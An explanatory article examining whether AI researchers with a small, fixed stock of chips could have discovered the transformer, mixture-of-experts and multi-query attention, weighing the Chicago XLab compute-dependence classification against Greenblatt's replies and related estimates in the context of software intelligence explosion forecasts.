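# Compute-dependent and compute-independent AI advances: could a software-only process have discovered the transformer?

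## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Almost all large language models use the transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017. The transformer is an architecture, meaning an arrangement of computing steps inside a neural network. Some advances in AI algorithms, probably including the transformer, help more when a developer uses more computing power. Forecasters disagree about whether researchers also need a lot of computing power to find such advances. The disagreement comes down to whether AI researchers, human or automated, would have found the transformer if they had had only a small, fixed stock of chips.

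Forecasters ask this question because of what may happen once AI systems do most AI research. A company with enough chips can quickly start more copies of an automated researcher, but new hardware arrives slowly. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. In the meantime, the automated researchers would have to rely largely on existing machines. A large automated workforce could find many of the biggest software improvements on those machines if small experiments are enough to reveal them. But if only very large experiments reveal them, most of the extra researchers would be waiting for chips.

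In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, without more hardware. "Software" here covers both algorithms and training data. As Epoch AI describes it, automated researchers improve the software, which makes them more capable or lets more of them run, and they then improve it further. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, AI systems improve themselves in this way and reach superintelligence within a few years. Henry Josephson (2025) wrote in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a key crux for such forecasts is whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones. The answer also affects how much export controls on chips can slow a country's AI research.

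### Compute, loss and compute-equivalent gain

Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. About two of the six operations for each parameter and token go into making a prediction, and four into working out how to correct the parameters. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

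FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies bought in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in training, and a well-run training job might reach 40% of that. A fixed stock of chips therefore provides a fixed amount of compute per month. A thousand H100s at 40% of peak deliver about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, enough for one run of 10²⁴ FLOP or a hundred thousand runs of 10¹⁹. Any automated researchers running on the same chips use part of that compute.

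Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible token. The loss measures how far off these predictions are, and lower is better. It is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 4 in this example. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model can compress the information in text. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after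 pretraining, but it doesn't include what the model gains from later reinforcement learning.

Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, and a scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to this pattern. (Other scaling laws use the size of the model or the amount of data.) A common form is

L(C) = E + A·C⁻ᵅ

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, A and α are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. E is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The rest shrinks slowly. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the second term by about 11%, and halving it takes roughly a million times as much compute. The practical use of such a curve is extrapolation: a developer trains several small models, fits the curve and reads off the loss to expect from a much larger one.

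Scaling laws also give researchers a way to put a number on a better algorithm. They ask how much compute the old method needs to reach a given loss and how much the new method needs to reach the same loss. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG:

CEG = (compute the old method needs) ÷ (compute the new method needs)

Suppose the old method needs 3 units of compute and the new one needs 1. The gain is then 3x. A developer who switches to the new method and still uses 3 units will get a model as good as the old method would have produced with 9, provided that the gain is still 3x at that level. Forecasters call those 9 units "effective compute", the actual compute multiplied by the gain. The gain that researchers measure on small models may be higher or lower on large ones.

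Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find such multipliers. Amodei said that many are around 1.2x, some are around 2x, and one of about 10x comes along every once in a while.

### Four architectures

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) was the standard network for language before the transformer. It processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a memory called the cell state, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. At each step, the network uses the new token and its own previous output to compute several "gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1. The updated memory is f × (old memory) + i × g, where the gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep and the gate i sets how much of the new material g to add. A last gate controls how much of the updated memory passes into the output. Because the memory never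 grows, each new token takes the same amount of work however long the text is. Updating the memory by addition also keeps the training signal from fading over many steps, a common failure in earlier recurrent networks. However, each step must wait for the previous one to finish, so chips that can do many thousands of multiplications at once spend much of their time idle unless the developer feeds them many separate texts together.

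A transformer has no such chain of steps along the text. Its central operation is attention. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's current representation by three matrices of parameters. It then multiplies the query of one token with the keys of the tokens before it, which yields a score for each pair, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The token's new representation is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of a whole text stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is

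softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

where d is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. In a language model the network also blocks every token from drawing on later ones. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads" with their own matrices, and then passes each token through a small feed-forward network. A large model stacks dozens of such layers.

The transformer mostly reduces the time chips spend waiting. During training the whole text is available from the start, so the chips can process all its positions together as a few large matrix multiplications, the operation they do most efficiently. Any token can also use information directly from any earlier one, whereas an LSTM has to fit everything it retains into one fixed-length memory. But the number of query-key pairs in a transformer grows with the square of the length of the text.

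Mixture-of-experts (MoE) lets designers add parameters to a model without a proportional increase in the compute it uses per token. In a transformer, they replace a layer's feed-forward network with many such networks, called "experts", and add a small router. The router computes a score for each expert and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. If a layer has 64 experts and each token passes through 2 of them, the layer stores the parameters of 64 networks but does the arithmetic of only 2 for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. MoE saves compute in both training and use, but it doesn't save memory, because the chips still have to hold every expert. Sending tokens between chips that hold different experts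 also takes time. Designers can use MoE layers in other networks too, including LSTMs.

Multi-query attention (MQA) is a smaller change that addresses a bottleneck found mainly when a trained transformer generates text. The model generates one token at a time, and for each new token it needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, which it stores in the KV cache. With a long text or many users, chips can spend more time fetching the cache from memory than doing arithmetic. In MQA, each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values instead of each having its own. For a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and value, at two bytes per number, this shrinks the cache for a 4,096-token text by a factor of 32, from about 2 gigabytes to about 64 megabytes. MQA hardly changes the compute needed for training. Some later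 models use a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values.

### How large training runs are

The runs in the dispute differ in size by a factor of about a trillion. Epoch AI discusses one of the smallest, in which researchers compared LSTMs with transformers at around 10¹⁵ FLOP. The figures for the upper range are Aatish Bhatia's estimates for OpenAI's GPT models, from *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a New York Times article in Italian translation. The last column of the table shows how long a single H100 would take to do each run at 40% of its peak speed.

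| Training run | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test of an architecture | – | 10¹⁵ | 2.5 seconds |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 12.5 hours |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 months |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 200 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,700 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 80,000 years |

The figures for recent models are outside estimates, because the companies do not publish the details of their training. They come from Epoch AI's data, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates in its trends dashboard that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months.

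Not every leading model is that large. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many of them far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that these included models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. Because he said "most", Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

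With growth this fast, what counts as a "small" experiment keeps changing. GPT-1's entire training run would now take half a day on one chip. But an experiment with 1% of the compute of GPT-6 Astra would use about half the compute that went into training GPT-4, and few organizations could afford it.

The dispute over the transformer took its present form in May 2025. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, argued in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that the three largest examples, the transformer, mixture of experts (MoE) and multi-query attention (MQA), had all originated in very small experiments.

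## The case that the largest advances needed large compute

Josephson's claim rested on research he had done with four colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). Foley, Guo and colleagues asked in *LLM-e Guess* (2025) how much further language models could improve if data center construction stopped and nobody made new chips. The group later added experiments in a revised version with Jack Sanderson as first author. They concluded that models would keep improving, but that the largest gains had come from advances that help mainly at high compute.

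The group's case against a software-only process starts from the observation that a few advances account for most of the progress in algorithms. If those advances do little for a small model, or even make it worse, researchers who can test only small models have no reason to keep them. In a February 2025 podcast interview that the group quotes, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said the company's researchers try many ideas at small scale, take the ones that seem to work to medium scale, and then move those that still work to larger experiments. Dean hoped that automation could make this search a hundred times faster. But an idea that helps only at large scale would fail the first test, and more automated researchers running the same test would reject it too. On this view, a large automated workforce with little compute would find many small improvements but miss an advance as large as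 the transformer.

Josephson likewise wrote that the pace of a takeoff would depend on how easily AI systems could find compute-dependent advances, which are rare and hard to verify. He expected export controls to slow the discovery of these advances but not to stop progress.

### The classification

The group compared each new algorithm with its predecessor at low and high compute. They called an advance compute-independent if it gave similar gains at both levels, and compute-dependent if it gave little benefit or did harm at low compute but gave a large benefit at high compute. They set aside a third category, "compute-unlocking" methods, such as software for spreading a training run over many chips, because these mainly make larger runs possible.

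To choose their cases, they followed successive models in the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families and picked algorithms that kept reappearing. Besides the transformer, MoE and MQA, the list has four entries:

- Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens. For a text of n tokens, the work grows with n√n instead of n².
- Rotary positional embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the score for a pair of tokens reflects the distance between them.
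- Layer normalization (LayerNorm) rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard average and spread, which makes training faster and more stable.
- FlashAttention performs ordinary attention in blocks that fit into a chip's fast memory. The arithmetic stays the same, but the chip spends less time moving data.

| Advance | Label | Estimated gain | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Compute-dependent | 20–50x | Training costs of translation systems |
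| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 4.8–7x | Models of Wikipedia text |
| MoE | Compute-dependent | 7–11x | Switch Transformer and DeepSeek-V3 |
| MQA | Compute-dependent | About 1x in training | Training time per token |
| RoPE | Compute-independent | 1.7x | A comparison with BERT |
| LayerNorm | Compute-independent | 1.67x | Training time of an LSTM |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1x in FLOP | Same arithmetic, but 2–4x faster |

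Josephson estimated that compute-dependent advances account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain. He did not show how he got this number, which depends on how one divides up gains that multiply. The three large compute-dependent gains multiply to between about 670x and 3,850x, and the compute-independent ones to about 2.8x. Comparing 670 directly with 2.8 gives a share above 99%, but multiplied gains add up only on a logarithmic scale, where the share is still 86% to 89%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a similar share for scale-dependent advances, based on its own scaling experiments.

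### How the transformer got its 20–50x

The transformer's figure comes from two divisions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture as a translation system and listed how much compute earlier systems had used in training. It measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches human translations.

For English to German, their smaller "base" transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and scored 27.3. The best earlier system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored 26.36. For English to French, their "big" transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored 41.8, against 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and 41.29 for the best earlier system. The ratios are about 23 and 52. (The first version of the Chicago paper mistakenly assigns the first pair of costs to English–French, where the base transformer scored only 38.1, below every listed rival.)

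Both of these rivals were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks, and each took eight times as much compute as one network. Against single networks, the transformer's advantage in compute was only about 3x to 7x. The real gain was probably larger than that, because the transformers also scored more than one BLEU point higher than any rival single network, but smaller than 20–50x, because an ensemble uses a lot of extra compute to gain a point or so. For English to German, a single LSTM with MoE layers had already come within 0.33 points of the best ensemble with about a quarter of the compute.

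Vaswani and colleagues also estimated compute from training time, the number of chips and each chip's sustained speed. If an LSTM left a chip partly idle, the idle time counted as compute. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the transformer using the hardware better rather than needing fewer operations.

The size of these runs is a more serious problem for the Chicago group's argument. The largest gain on the group's list comes from transformers trained with 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than the systems they beat used and about the same as the group's own "low-compute" experiments. The test model in the first version of the paper had 8 layers and a width of 512, or about 50 million parameters, and trained on about 13 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, each run took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, slightly more than the base transformer of 2017.

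The 20–50x figure is evidence that the transformer already helped at a scale the group treats as small. Josephson's blog post defines a compute-independent advance as one whose benefits "appear at small scales and continue or accelerate as scale increases". By that definition, the transformer would count as compute-independent.

The group's second reason for their label was research showing that LSTMs are more efficient than transformers at small scale, which they cited from *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021). Droppo and Elibol trained both kinds of network to predict the next stretch of a speech recording, using up to 23,000 hours of voice commands. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. They measured a scaling-law exponent α of 0.197 for the transformer and 0.167 for the LSTM, and predicted from these curves that the transformer would eventually be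 more efficient. This supports the idea that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least for speech. The two researchers also spotted the trend before the transformer had overtaken the LSTM.

### The other estimates

Several of the other gains are also shaky. For sparse attention, the group multiplied two savings from one paper. *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019) reported that a sparse model with 95 million parameters predicted Wikipedia text as well as an earlier model with 277 million, and that its training steps took 42% as long as those of a model with full attention. Multiplying the savings gives 4.8x if the smaller model counts as a twofold saving, or about 7x with the exact ratio of parameters. But the two savings come from comparisons with different models. The full-attention model was the same size as the sparse model and predicted the text almost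 as well, and the gain over it was about 2.4x in training time per step.

The lower MoE figure comes from *Switch Transformers* (Fedus and Zoph, 2021), which reported pretraining up to seven times faster than with two ordinary transformers, T5-Base and T5-Large. Against T5-XXL, a much larger model, the speedup was four times. These comparisons differed in more than size, so they don't prove that the gain shrinks with scale, but they don't show that it grows either. The group's other evidence that MoE gains grow came from DeepSeek's tests. A 2-billion-parameter MoE model matched a competitor that used 1.5 times its compute, but that competitor was also an MoE model, so the result measures the benefit of a better kind of MoE rather than of MoE itself. A 16-billion-parameter MoE model matched LLaMA 2 7B with 40% of the compute.

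To estimate the gain from RoPE, the group divided BERT's 110 million parameters by 65 million, which they gave as the size of an equally good model with RoPE. *RoFormer* (2021), which introduced RoPE, tested no such model. It added RoPE to the standard base version of BERT and found that the modified model learned faster. The 65 million figure may have come from the base transformer of 2017, which had that many parameters. The error probably matters little, because the Chicago group's own tests suggest a gain of about 1.4x to 1.5x.

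MQA fits the classification least well, because it has almost no effect on the compute needed for training. The group classified it as compute-dependent because memory becomes a bigger problem as models grow. But in the test they cite, MQA made even a small translation model generate text 12 times faster, cutting the time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds.

### The training experiments

The group also ran its own tests of some of the advances. They trained a baseline using nanoGPT, a compact public implementation of GPT-2, on web text for 50,000 steps. Then they trained versions with one or more of the changes and looked for the point where each version matched the baseline's loss. They calculated the compute-equivalent gain from the compute used up to that point. A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

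Josephson's post and the first version of the paper report an earlier, smaller set of tests on a single model size. The post gives that size as about 165 million parameters, which does not match the dimensions in the paper. MQA was the only compute-dependent advance in the main results. The group left out MoE because their model was too small for it, and sparse attention because they could not implement it efficiently. A rough attempt at sparse attention gave a gain of about 0.5.

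The revised paper has results for sparse attention and for two model sizes:

| Change to the baseline | Gain at about 50M parameters | Gain at about 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MQA | 0.673 | 0.931 |
| Sparse attention | 0.515 | 0.964 |
| LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

These results fit part of the group's argument. Someone with only the smaller model would have seen both compute-dependent changes do harm, while the combined compute-independent changes cut the compute needed by more than two-thirds. The harm almost disappeared at the larger size.

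But neither compute-dependent change reached 1, and even 1 would mean parity, not a benefit. Tests at two model sizes cannot show whether the gain would level off near 1 or keep rising. For MQA, parity is about the best result one could expect, because its purpose is to make text generation more efficient, not to lower the loss. Greenblatt made this point about the earlier tests. MoE, which has the second-largest estimated gain on the list, remained untested.

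The compute-independent changes also fit the classification poorly. By definition, their gain should have stayed about the same, but it fell from 3.48x to 1.80x when the model roughly doubled in size. All three results moved toward 1. One possible explanation is that the larger model was less sensitive to any change after 50,000 steps, perhaps because it was further from the end of its training. If so, the table would be weak evidence about which advances depend on compute.

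Some of the numbers also conflict. At the larger size, the baseline finished with a loss of 3.542, MQA with 3.535 and sparse attention with 3.418. Both changes reached a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps, and neither should add compute per step, so both should have a gain above 1. Sparse attention lowered the loss by 0.124. In the first set of tests, LayerNorm lowered it by 0.10, and the group credited it with a gain of more than 2x. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already useful at 110 million parameters.

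The first version of the paper contains another error in how it converts training steps into FLOP. The group multiplied the number of steps by the average share of the chip's peak speed that the training used, which gives a method a lower score if it keeps the chip busier. FlashAttention's run used almost exactly as many operations as the baseline's (250 minutes at 15.0% of peak speed, against 330 minutes at 11.3%), but it got a score of 0.71 to 0.81, as if it had wasted compute. The same error lowered the gain from the three combined changes to between 3.03x and 3.14x, from about 3.5x, the figure that Josephson gives in his post.

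Josephson acknowledged several limits. The group classified the advances by combining small experiments with a reading of the literature, and did not test each one across a wide range of scales. They measured pretraining loss, not performance on tasks. They left out reinforcement learning, other training after pretraining, and methods that use more compute when a model answers. They also treated training data as fixed, which may be a large omission, since most software progress might come from better data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

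### What DeepSeek-V3 adds

The group's main recent example is DeepSeek-V3. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed about as well or slightly worse. Llama took about 11 times as many GPU-hours, which is at the upper end of the group's estimate for MoE.

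They took DeepSeek's model as evidence that better algorithms can greatly reduce the compute a strong model needs, so freezing the hardware would not stop progress. But Josephson argued that the most important algorithms DeepSeek used, including MoE, work best at scale. He saw the model as evidence that even a company short of chips relies on compute-dependent advances.

Foley and colleagues noted that the comparison is imprecise, because the chips differed and DeepSeek had also redesigned its attention layers and used lower-precision arithmetic. But MoE could plausibly explain most of the difference. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion, also a ratio of 11. With similar amounts of training text, Llama would need about 11 times as many FLOP.

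The example is weaker evidence about discovery. DeepSeek did not invent MoE, and the 2.788 million chip-hours cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to the design. DeepSeek also had plenty of compute by most researchers' standards. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that many chip-hours would provide about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the estimate for GPT-3.5. However, the company began its work on MoE with much smaller models, including the one with 2 billion parameters.

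### How small is a small experiment?

In his post, Josephson answered an objection from Tom Davidson, who introduced the compute-equivalent gain with colleagues in 2023. Davidson argued that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also pointed out that algorithmic progress had not slowed, even though the world could do fewer and fewer runs at the frontier.

Josephson called this a fair point but replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than independent researchers have. He thought such mid-scale experiments, together with theory and good judgment, probably give enough signal to identify compute-dependent advances without constant frontier runs.

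This is the most defensible version of his position. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40% of peak speed deliver about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-1. An advance that shows up only in experiments of that size would be out of reach for most university groups.

It also weakens the case against a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips is fixed but could be large. A company with 100,000 H100s could run more than 4,000 such experiments a month if it used the chips for nothing else.

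## The case that small experiments were enough

Greenblatt replied to Josephson in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where Josephson had also posted his essay. He argued that the Chicago group had studied the wrong property by asking whether an advance helps as much at low compute as at high compute. The relevant question for a researcher with few chips is whether small experiments can reveal the improvements that work at large scale. An advance can give a much bigger gain in a large run than in a small one and still be easy to find with small experiments.

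Greenblatt took his evidence from the group's own list. He estimated that the final experiments behind the transformer, MoE and MQA took about 10¹⁹ FLOP each, around seven orders of magnitude less than the frontier runs of 2025. He described this as about an hour on an H100, though at 40% of the chip's peak speed it would take about seven hours. His figure is at least the right order of magnitude for the transformer, since Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated that all the training runs in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total.

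Greenblatt thought the researchers had probably first noticed each improvement in even smaller runs, with 5 to 100 times less compute. That would be 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 4 to 90 minutes on one H100. The larger runs presumably helped to verify the improvements, but he doubted that they were essential, because the researchers could probably have done a careful scaling analysis instead. He therefore rejected the claim that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

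### Growing gains can still be predictable

The Chicago group worried that small tests would filter out the best ideas. Greenblatt answered that careful researchers could, in principle, predict a big gain at large scale even if the gain at small scale were minimal or negative.

Suppose, for example, that a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 1 at 10¹⁸ and 2 at 10¹⁹. A researcher who tests it only at 10¹⁷ will conclude that it doubles the compute needed for training and discard it, but testing at all three levels will show that the gain doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. If the pattern holds, the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP will be 128x. Running both the old and the new method at all three levels takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 15 hours on one H100.

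The argument is weakest in assuming that the pattern holds. Greenblatt agreed that, other things being equal, small experiments are less informative when gains vary with scale, and said the question was how much less. One commenter thought OpenAI had settled the matter by forecasting GPT-4's performance from far smaller runs. Another, who considered GPT-4.5 a failure, asked whether OpenAI had also known how that model would turn out.

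Researchers may not have needed to extrapolate to see the transformer's advantage. Greenblatt wrote that it is "well known to be a huge improvement even at very small scale", though he wasn't sure the same was true of MoE. Later experiments support him on the transformer. In the results that Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes, its gain over the LSTM was already about 6x at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is large enough to notice without fitting any curves.

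### The test of multi-query attention

Greenblatt also objected that the group had judged MQA by its training loss, which doesn't measure how efficiently a model generates text. He thought the tests confirmed only that the compute-independent advances help at small scale.

The original MQA paper supports his claim. In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) compared translation models with 211 million parameters each, widening the MQA model's feed-forward layers to match the standard model's size. The MQA model's loss was slightly worse, at 1.439 against 1.424. Language models with 192 million parameters showed the same pattern, with a perplexity of 30.2 for MQA and 29.9 for standard attention. Training took almost the same time for both. Anyone who judged MQA by its training loss in 2019 would have thought it slightly worse than standard attention, even though the MQA translation model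 generated text 12 times faster.

Josephson thought MQA had minimal benefit at small scale. Greenblatt instead suspected that few people cared about the cost of generating text at the time, which fits the speedup Shazeer measured.

Researchers can also work out the benefit for a large model without training one. The memory that a transformer needs for the keys and values of one text is

memory = 2 × layers × heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

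where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and "heads" counts only the heads that have their own keys and values. For a model with 32 layers, 32 heads and a head size of 128, a text of 8,192 tokens at two bytes per number takes

2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 4.3 billion bytes

or 4.3 gigabytes. With MQA, the number of heads in the formula falls from 32 to 1, and the memory falls to about 134 megabytes.

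These figures determine how many users a chip can serve. A model of this shape has about 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. The remaining 66 gigabytes can hold the keys and values of about 15 such texts with standard attention and nearly 500 with MQA. MQA also reduces the time spent reading memory, because the chip has to read a text's keys and values again for every token it adds. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, an H100 needs about 1.3 milliseconds to read the 4.3 gigabytes for standard attention and 0.04 milliseconds to read the 134 megabytes for MQA.

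The same formula applies to a model that nobody has built yet. With 80 layers and 64 heads of the same size, the keys and values for 8,192 tokens would take 21.5 gigabytes, and MQA would reduce them to 336 megabytes. MQA always shrinks the keys and values by a factor equal to the number of heads, so the saving grows as designers add heads to larger models. By the Chicago group's definition this makes MQA compute-dependent, but multiplication is enough to calculate the saving without building the larger model.

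Shazeer did a similar analysis before reporting any experiments. He divided the amount of memory a chip must access by the number of operations it must perform. When a standard transformer generates text, this ratio is proportional to

n/d + 1/b

where n is the length of the text, d is the width of the model and b is the number of texts the chip handles at once. The second term comes from loading the model's parameters, and a chip can make it small by handling many texts together, since they all use the same parameters. That doesn't help with the first term, because every text has its own keys and values. MQA divides the first term by the number of heads. Chips can do arithmetic up to about a hundred times faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, so a ratio near 1 leaves them waiting most of the time.

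However, the formula can't show how much quality a model loses when its heads share keys and values. Shazeer needed training runs to measure that, and a developer might reasonably want to repeat them on a bigger model before relying on MQA. One commenter in the thread thought small experiments plus a simple extrapolation of memory use would be enough to discover grouped-query attention, the later compromise, and to be confident in it. That seems plausible for a change whose main benefit can be calculated and whose main risk is a small drop in quality. It is less obvious for the transformer or MoE, where the benefit itself is a lower loss.

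### How representative are the three examples?

Greenblatt pointed out that the transformer, MoE and MQA are on the list because they were large single advances, which makes them unrepresentative. Researchers can spot a large advance more easily, so they tend to find it earlier and in smaller experiments. A large advance is also more likely to help over a wide range of scales. He took the examples from the paper he was criticizing.

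This caveat limits what his reply can prove. Three counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that the largest advances needed large compute, but they don't show that small experiments would reveal most of the smaller improvements a developer accumulates over a year. A 5% improvement is hard to distinguish from random variation between two small runs, whereas a sixfold gain is not.

Barnett's catalogue is a broader sample. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, with an estimate, where possible, of the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Nine needed a negligible number of operations, in many cases because they do the same calculation more efficiently and so require no full training run. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if regulators had limited each project either to the compute used to train GPT-2 or to eight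 H100s.

These results are more mixed than Greenblatt's three examples. Many useful innovations came from experiments that a university could afford, but about half came from larger ones. For innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total used in experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which would take a thousand H100s a month. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier runs has risen fivefold a year since 2020, so if both estimates are right, the typical experiment has become smaller relative to frontier runs.

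Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed an innovation at scale, so they understate the compute researchers used. But these researchers had little reason to save compute. With less of it, they would probably have run smaller tests and stopped unpromising ones sooner, so some innovations whose totals exceed a given compute limit might still have been possible under it.

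Greenblatt had two more reservations. He thought the versions of MoE and attention in current models probably owe something to larger experiments, although it was unclear how much these refinements add and plausible that small experiments could have found them too. He also considered it "quite plausible" that the unpublished methods of leading companies carry over less predictably from small to large models. Public papers can't settle this, and Barnett's catalogue covers only published work. Greenblatt therefore left open how predictable these methods are, and whether enough areas of research are predictable for a large automated workforce to make fast progress.

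### The pace of progress at a fixed scale

In the most important reply in the thread, a commenter accepted that small experiments might find large advances, but pointed out that if most breakthroughs help more at higher compute, algorithmic progress may have kept its pace only because developers kept scaling up. With compute held constant, researchers would then face much steeper diminishing returns. The commenter suggested estimating the effect from how much smaller the gains are at low compute and how quickly developers have scaled up. Someone replied that this was a good point and wondered whether algorithmic progress had really been steady.

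Measured efficiency can rise without new ideas. Suppose developers switch to a method whose gain over the old one is 10x at this year's compute and 20x at next year's. Someone who compares each year's models with the old method will see the gain double, but it would have stayed at 10x if compute had not grown.

Forethought, a research organization, has since quantified this using *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. With the growth in compute between 2017 and 2025, the total gain from better algorithms is about 21,400x, so efficiency doubled roughly every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is only about 155x, or a doubling every 13 months. Almost all of the 155x comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

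The larger figure depends on extending curves from small experiments over about five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI notes, so the exact ratio is not very reliable. But even if the gap is much smaller, the commenter is right that the rate of progress while compute was growing fast is a poor guide to the rate when compute stays fixed.

If a company has a fixed stock of chips and its largest runs use 10²⁶ FLOP, a new scale-dependent advance will immediately give it the full gain at that scale, not just the gain available at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The company loses only the further gains that its existing methods would have brought with more compute. To keep up the old pace, its researchers would have to replace those gains with additional discoveries.

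Forethought adds that scale can make an advance easier to notice. If nobody had found the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, instead of 1,000 for a well-built one, and no researcher could have missed it. On this view, more compute can partly replace skill. A group with less compute might still find the same advance, but it would have to tune its experiments more carefully and recognize a smaller difference.

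Another commenter saw a danger in the same facts. If one architecture accounts for so much of past progress, an automated search might happen to find its successor using compute that nobody monitors, and whoever ran the search might suddenly overtake their competitors.

### What remains of the first position

Greenblatt's reply refutes the claim that researchers needed large compute to discover the largest advances, and the Chicago group's revised paper doesn't make that claim. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) write that the label "compute-dependent" refers to where researchers validate and fully realize the benefits of an advance. They also write that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments, and that MoE had already proved useful in smaller models. On discovery, the paper is therefore closer to Greenblatt's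 reply than to Josephson's essay.

The claim about benefits is stronger. Greenblatt did not dispute that the best improvements help more at larger scales, and he agreed that cutting the supply of compute would slow research substantially.

The first position is strongest on validation. The three advances are known successes, so we can learn little from them about how many other ideas looked equally good in a small run, a problem of false positives that one commenter raised. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." It also gives the examples of training a model with human feedback and training it to reason step by step. Researchers could have had these ideas while working with small models, but the methods would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, and someone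 had to scale them up to see whether they worked.

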